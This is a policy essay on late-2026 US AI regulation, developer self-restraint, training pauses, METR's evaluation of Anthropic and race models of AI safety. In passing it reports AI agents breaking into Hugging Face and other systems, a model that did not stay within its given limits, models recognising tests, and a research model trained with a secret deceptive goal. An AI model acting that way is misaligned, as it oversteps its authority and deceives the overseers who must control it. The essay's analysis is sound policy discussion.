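The reply depends on a policy that Washington has applied unevenly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model. In November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

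### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican members of the House to override a presidential veto if everyone voted.

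A veto of AI legislation is a real possibility. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", and he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hold the industry back. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong legislation had become much more likely, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

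The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The original version would also override state laws on how companies build models, though this provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan is now revising the bill to override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, which may give the government more control over development but lose the Republican support the bill needs.

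*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible, wants federal safety standards and independent audits before release. National Law Review describes the standards as enforceable, but the Cato Institute welcomes them in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* because the agency that would write them usually issues voluntary guidance. Democrats will have to agree among themselves on whether the standards should be enforceable or voluntary before they can negotiate with anyone else.

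Federal rules on reporting and audits look achievable in the next two years, especially if Congress attaches them to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. A federal power to stop training runs looks unlikely unless he changes his mind, perhaps after a serious accident. Limits on chip exports have a better chance because leaders of both parties in the House support them.

The states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and could copy California's law or go beyond it. But in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous, and Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the election did not rescind that order. A state that gave its officials the power to block training would probably have to defend the law in court.

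## The case for relying on responsible developers

As long as no American law lets officials stop a training run, the decision belongs to the developers. Some people think it should stay with them, provided that careful companies are in the lead. Their argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the danger depends on who builds the AI and how.
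3. Developers know their own models better than regulators do, and can act faster.
4. Research on making advanced AI safe requires access to the most advanced models.
5. When one developer adopts a good practice, others copy it.

If all five claims are true, a careful company does more good by building frontier models than by staying out, and a government that slows it down may only help a worse company.

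Even if somebody is bound to build powerful AI, the timing matters. A careful company that joins the competition may bring the date forward and leave less time for safety research. If some developers are careless, that is a reason to want a careful company in the lead, but also to bind the others by law, since relying on developers would mean relying on the careless ones too.

The claim that developers know more and act faster has better support. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, while the EU took about nine years to ban undressing apps. According to Fortune (2026), after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a monitoring tool that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. A legislature would have needed far longer to require such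 a tool. But OpenAI's engineers took until July to understand traffic they saw in May, so better access to the facts doesn't guarantee that a developer will interpret them correctly.

The claim about research is partly right. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. An experiment like this needs a capable model that researchers can retrain, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. Outsiders could do the same work if a developer gave them enough access. The claim is stronger for problems that appear only in the most advanced models, such as recognising when they are being tested.

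### The race to the top

Amodei calls the spread of good practice a "race to the top". In his account, a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to adopt it. Rivals can also use the safety techniques that the company publishes. He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

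Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he has reason to remember the successes. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practices they think it favors, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts good staff.

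Outside evaluation is a more public test of whether other developers follow a responsible one. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Seventeen days later, six companies signed an accord that included outside checks. That is very fast for a new practice to spread. However, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI might have accepted more scrutiny even without Anthropic's example.

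Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Suppose that, without a certain company, powerful AI would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The company's example cuts the risk by a fifth, and so would each extra year of safety research. If the company's presence brings powerful AI forward by one year, the two effects cancel out and the risk stays at 10 per cent. If it brings it forward by two years, the risk rises to 12.5 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's belief that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy is a matter of judgement.

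He also says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for the lead. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a strategy that gets other companies to copy those standards but also makes them build faster.

### Who would leave it to the companies

Amodei does not defend relying on developers alone. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a law that covers training as well as release. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Altman comes closer to relying on developers alone in one respect. He would welcome federal rules, but said in September that companies need not wait for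 them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Although no law requires it, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

Most people who would leave matters to the companies oppose binding law. The Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves, and Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down. The technology analyst Ben Thompson called that proposal unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who complained about unchecked officials, also belongs in this group. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that exemptions for low-revenue companies spare them the cost of compliance.

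Few of these objections depend on trusting the developers. Their main point is that officials with the power to stop AI would be worse than the developers, because they would know less, might abuse the power, and would answer to whoever held office. The Commerce Department's suspension of Claude Fable 5 gives these objections some support, but it also shows that officials can stop a model even without an AI law.

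A more modest argument for voluntary action is that companies can try out a practice before lawmakers decide whether to require it. If a safety test doesn't work, a company can drop it much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law requiring it. This argument treats voluntary practice as preparation for law, so it doesn't support the case against binding rules.

### When companies held back

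During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave up time or sales on several occasions when no law required it. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find thousands of unpatched flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave access to about forty companies instead of selling the model to everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software engineer, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. But an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

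OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

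Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and the engineers could return only after their teams met set security criteria (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company has also held back general release of some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse.

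| Step | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Months of wider sales | Who could buy the model, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning in August | Two weeks of that training | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation in September | An undisclosed amount of progress | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October release | That the model did not appear, but not why |
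| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | A statement to investors, but not the original or actual start dates |

These steps are good evidence that some developers will make sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence that developers will do so early enough, because OpenAI's pauses followed a serious incident. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of this, since Amodei describes it as proactive, but smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. These staff moves may matter more than when training starts.

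Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models in November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that noted the contrast between such releases and the companies' public calls for restraint. Altman had said that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping, so the contrast isn't quite hypocrisy. But although the public can see the releases, it has to take the companies' word for most of the restraint.

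### When promises were optional

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and information sharing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

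A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since the study could count only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The wide spread of scores confirms that developers differ. But it also counts against the idea of a race to the top, because two years after the companies publicly made the same promises, many still showed little sign of matching the best.

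Companies can also skip an optional check when it is inconvenient. Anthropic reportedly decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before releasing it. No law required the company to submit it, and the institute could do nothing about the decision. The missed test does not show that the model was dangerous, but optional tests offer the least protection when a developer is in a hurry or has something to hide. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

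### What the evaluators were allowed to see

Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators but still does not give them an employee's full access. The best-documented case of outsiders working inside a developer is METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment and began well before it.

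METR had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. METR could give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

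McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial secrecy and the risk that the evidence could show other developers how to speed up their AI research. The second reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the study. But it only justifies withholding the evidence from the public and rivals. A government agency that could keep secrets might still examine it.

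The disagreement over Anthropic's own warning threshold matters more than the missing data. Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research, and until a law changes this, the company both sets them and decides whether it has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further: Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

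### Twice as fast as before

METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

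METR was confident that faster growth in training runs had not caused the acceleration in progress. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this figure. If the figure refers to the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

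The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

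Anthropic's recent restraint is small compared with this acceleration. If the company made no progress for six weeks of a year and advanced at twice the old speed for the other 46, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old speed. The actual delay affects only pretraining, so the loss should be smaller. A company can therefore sincerely worry about the pace of AI and still move much faster than before. The acceleration is not evidence of a broken promise, because most of the period that METR studied came before Amodei's call to slow down.

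The finding also counts in Anthropic's favour in one way, because the company invited METR to study it and METR published an awkward result shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A developer that cared only about appearances would have avoided the study. But METR examined only Anthropic, so nobody knows whether less open developers are accelerating just as much.

### Who decides which developer is responsible

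Relying on responsible developers requires someone to identify them. The companies cannot do it themselves, because they all claim to be careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, but OpenAI itself had withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous to release. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. A company can look more responsible than its rivals without looking responsible enough for the danger involved, and a policy of trusting the best developer available only compares developers with each other.

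The race to the top depends on recruits and customers, who can see whether a company publishes safety reports but not whether it follows them when a deadline is close. An evaluator with full access could see much more, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to a developer that fails, because inspection without consequences doesn't control the company.

Outsiders also have trouble verifying a pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Satellite images and electricity records would not confirm a pause, because data centres stay busy with customers' requests and smaller experiments. An evaluator with access to records of which jobs ran on which chips could check both the delay and Anthropic's 14-day rule against using a new model to develop its successor. Amodei's essay says that an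 evaluator could judge whether work falls under the rule's exemption for safety research, but it does not say that anyone is doing so.

### What public shareholders change

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month. It also listed its safety measures among the risks to investors, because they could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and shareholders may press the company to shorten its next pause.

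The listing makes such claims somewhat easier to believe. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties that an optimistic essay on safety doesn't risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which suspects the company of marketing, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But securities law protects investors from being misled about the value of their shares, and gives nobody the right to insist that a pause continue.

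So far investors have not punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But the company was joining a widely followed share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. The delay was also an easy test, because it was only six weeks long and was announced days after a record share sale. A long delay while a rival was taking Anthropic's customers would be a better test.

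Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Vox reported in 2023 that the founders were also giving control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial stake in the company. These arrangements allow the directors to choose caution but do not require it, and the public cannot enforce them.

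Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising, citing the essay published eleven days after the listing. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any statement would have come close to one of these events.

### The White House Accord

The American government has come close to relying on developers alone. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

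The Accord has more content than that suggests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training as well as after release, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults corrected.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
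- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

On paper, the Accord reaches further into development than most American law does. Its first layer addresses exactly what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. But it names no common auditor and no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. A company could choose a lenient auditor, just as Boeing could pressure the engineers who were supposed to represent the regulator. The Accord also doesn't require a company to stop training when an audit goes badly.

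The Accord might have some legal force indirectly, through the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices, if a signatory publicly claimed to follow it while ignoring it. The commission would first have to find out about the breach, and the courts would have to decide whether a promise to the president counts as a promise to customers.

On the same day, Trump ordered officials to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. If the Accord became binding, that definition could determine which systems the rules covered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

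## Whether restraint by some developers can stop the others

The White House Accord leaves each company to decide when to hold back. Many people in the industry doubt that one company's caution can achieve much, because other developers would soon build whatever it refused to. They argue that if rivals are close behind, a pause by one developer changes who leads more than it changes when a dangerous capability arrives. Whether this is true depends mainly on how far ahead the developer is and how long it pauses.

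### What one developer's pause can delay

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* months and pauses for *T* months, while the rival keeps its own pace. The developer will reach the next dangerous capability *T* months later than planned, and the rival will reach it *L* months after the developer's original date. The capability arrives on the earlier of these dates, so the pause delays it by the smaller of *T* and *L*. The leads and pauses in this table are illustrative.

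| Who pauses | Lead over the nearest developer still working | Length of pause | Delay to the capability | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3 months | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | Ahead by about 7 weeks |
| One developer | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | Behind by 3 months |
| One of two level developers | None | 6 weeks | None | Behind by 6 weeks |
| One of two level developers | None | 6 months | None | Behind by 6 months |
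| Both level developers | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months | Ahead by 3 months |

If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, the pause is fully effective and the developer stays in front. It could pause for six weeks once more, but not twice more unless it rebuilt its lead in between. If it paused for six months instead, its rival would take the lead after three months and the rest of the pause would be wasted. The argument is therefore right about long pauses and evenly matched competitors, but wrong about a short pause by a clear leader.

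Losing the lead matters if some developers are more careful than others. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines that rapid development has an 80 per cent chance of going well under Anthropic and 60 per cent under anyone else. On those figures, a pause that handed the lead to a rival would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent, unless the extra time made the rival safer. The figures are guesses, and any developer could make similar guesses that favour itself.

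The calculation also leaves out harm that a developer causes by itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, and stopping those tests would have prevented the break-in regardless of what other developers were doing. Competition does not justify continuing a training run or test that the company cannot control.

### How large the leads are

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in describing the race as close, since a close race makes Anthropic's six-week delay look like a larger sacrifice. But the figures fit what Tech Trenches reports he said about the lead Anthropic gave up by holding back Claude Mythos.

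In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz believes the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that Chinese developers would catch up and then push the frontier much further. A follower can catch up partly by copying, but it has nobody to copy once it is in front. The calculation leaves this out and assumes that the rival would overtake without slowing down.

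How far the leading companies are ahead of open-weight models probably depends on the task. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the best open-weight models may be about as far behind as the best Chinese models. There may have been no gap for the exploit code that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, since Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could write it too. Once a published model has a dangerous ability, a pause by the leading companies cannot make that ability unavailable.

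On these figures, Anthropic's six-week delay probably postponed the frontier, provided that the company was ahead. A six-month pause would have lasted longer than its lead. But if every American developer paused for six months, the frontier would move back by the full six months, because the nearest rival would be Chinese. Coordination among a handful of American companies could increase the possible delay from a few months to between 6 and 12 months, even without China's agreement.

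The faster a developer is advancing, the more progress it loses by pausing. METR estimates that Anthropic now advances nearly twice as fast as before. If so, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in a six-week pause as it would previously have lost in eleven weeks.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing teams trade safety for speed. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

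A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

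*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, they never start cutting and choose complete safety.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team's lead, Δ, limits how cautious it can be, as with the pause. The second team can overtake the leader only by accepting a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, the extra danger of doing so outweighs the benefit of winning, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

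The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

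Adding teams to an AI race usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information increases the danger. The danger is never greater when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger, if there is any. For five teams that know everyone's capability, with *μ* = 2, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 45 per cent.

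Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release one model after another and can change their precautions as they learn. The model is more useful for showing that teams may choose a high risk of disaster even when they all want to avoid one.

### Whether rivals would keep their pace

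A pause by the leader can slow its rivals, because they learn from its published research and can train on its models' answers. This effect is missing from the pause calculation, in which the rival carries on as before. Suppose a rival three months behind moves at half speed during the leader's six-month pause. It does three months' work, so the two are level when the pause ends, and the next capability arrives six months later than it would have without the pause.

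A pause in training would not end this help immediately, because the leader would probably keep selling its existing models. Dearnaley believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result. This is one commenter's view, but if he is right, a cautious developer can extend its lead without speeding up its own research.

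Better security also protects a developer's lead, since a thief who copies a model can wipe out that lead in a day. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A developer that pauses to do such work may protect more of its lead than it gives up.

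Rivals may also pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining from November, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. There is no sign that they coordinated, and OpenAI complains that it cannot see what standards its rivals follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies should use the extra time to add serious preventative controls.

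In the model, information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. OpenAI wants to know about rivals' precautions, so its demand for openness doesn't conflict with that finding. Its decision to publish its own perplexity scores is riskier, because they may show a competitor how close it is to catching up. The scores would be more useful once developers had a common limit to check them against.

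A pause can also influence governments. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that pausing would credibly signal that a company considers the risks serious, and could prompt action on the problem all developers share. They expect a much weaker reaction to a company that reports an unacceptable risk and carries on. If a pause led to a law binding every developer, its effect could far outlast the company's lead. Anthropic announced its delay together with proposals for legislation, but Congress has had only days to respond.

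### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

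Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one could require a very costly pause.

The new policy promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams:

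- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads follows the same logic as the pause calculation, because it commits the company to caution only while it has a lead to give up. But neither promise covers the situation Anthropic fears most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

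Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to think that a weaker, honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that others will use the change as an excuse. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which is some evidence of a race to the top, but companies that copied a strong commitment may also follow Anthropic in removing it.

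In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge it would never have to keep. In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining regardless of what its rivals did.

### Why the argument also supports binding rules

Developers often argue that they cannot stop because their rivals would continue. That is at least as good an argument for a law that makes every developer take the same precautions. In the version of the race model where teams know nothing about capabilities, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning whether they all cut safety equally or not at all. A rule requiring complete safety from every team would therefore remove the risk of disaster that these cuts create, without changing any team's chance of winning.

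Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in the policy that dropped its pledge, writing that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without regulatory input. Williams and Freund replied in early 2026 that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's head has since called for much stricter laws, although the bill the company drafted in October was far narrower.

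One way to test whether a developer opposes a pause because of its rivals is to ask whether it would accept a pause that also bound them. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause by everyone would remove only the first concern. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose such a pause, in which case competition is not his decisive reason.

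By this argument, a developer cannot consistently say that it would be more careful if its rivals were and also that the law should leave all of them alone. The argument doesn't establish how strict a common rule should be. A bad rule that binds every developer harms them all, and leaves none free to show that a different approach works better.

### Agreements between companies

Developers could try to agree on common limits without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting the yearly growth of frontier capability, with a new international organisation to back up the agreement. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared thresholds is less specific about enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the company doesn't explain what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limits.

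Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products could look like a cartel. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

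It is reasonable to suspect that AI developers that set their own common limits could agree on weak safeguards and call the result a safety standard. In a similar case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required.

The risk under competition law depends on what companies agree to. Sharing a method for testing models restricts competition much less than promising not to train beyond a certain capability. A company that decides alone to pause has made no agreement. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from competition law, or it could impose the limit itself and so bind companies that refused to sign. Amodei wants governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, but the government's role would reduce the legal risk only if it had a proper basis in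 law.

Some companies would probably refuse a voluntary limit. Nvidia, whose head opposed Amodei's call to slow down, profits from selling chips to all the competing developers. Mowshowitz names xAI and Meta as developers that might game mandatory risk reports if they chose to. But a pause can be useful even if not every developer joins. If the only developer that refused were nine months behind, the others could stop for up to nine months before it overtook them. If a company at the frontier refused, the agreement would delay nothing.

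### The same problem between states

A government that restrains its own developers faces much the same problem as a company that pauses alone. By Amodei's figures, the United States could stop frontier development for 6 months, and perhaps 12, before China caught up. Beyond that, American restraint would mostly change which country led. A pause by Chinese developers would not delay the frontier while they were behind, but it would lengthen the American lead, so the United States could pause for longer. Restraint by either country would therefore achieve more if the other joined in.

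Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. These aims may conflict, because the controls may give China less reason to trust an American offer to slow down. They may also increase hostility, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

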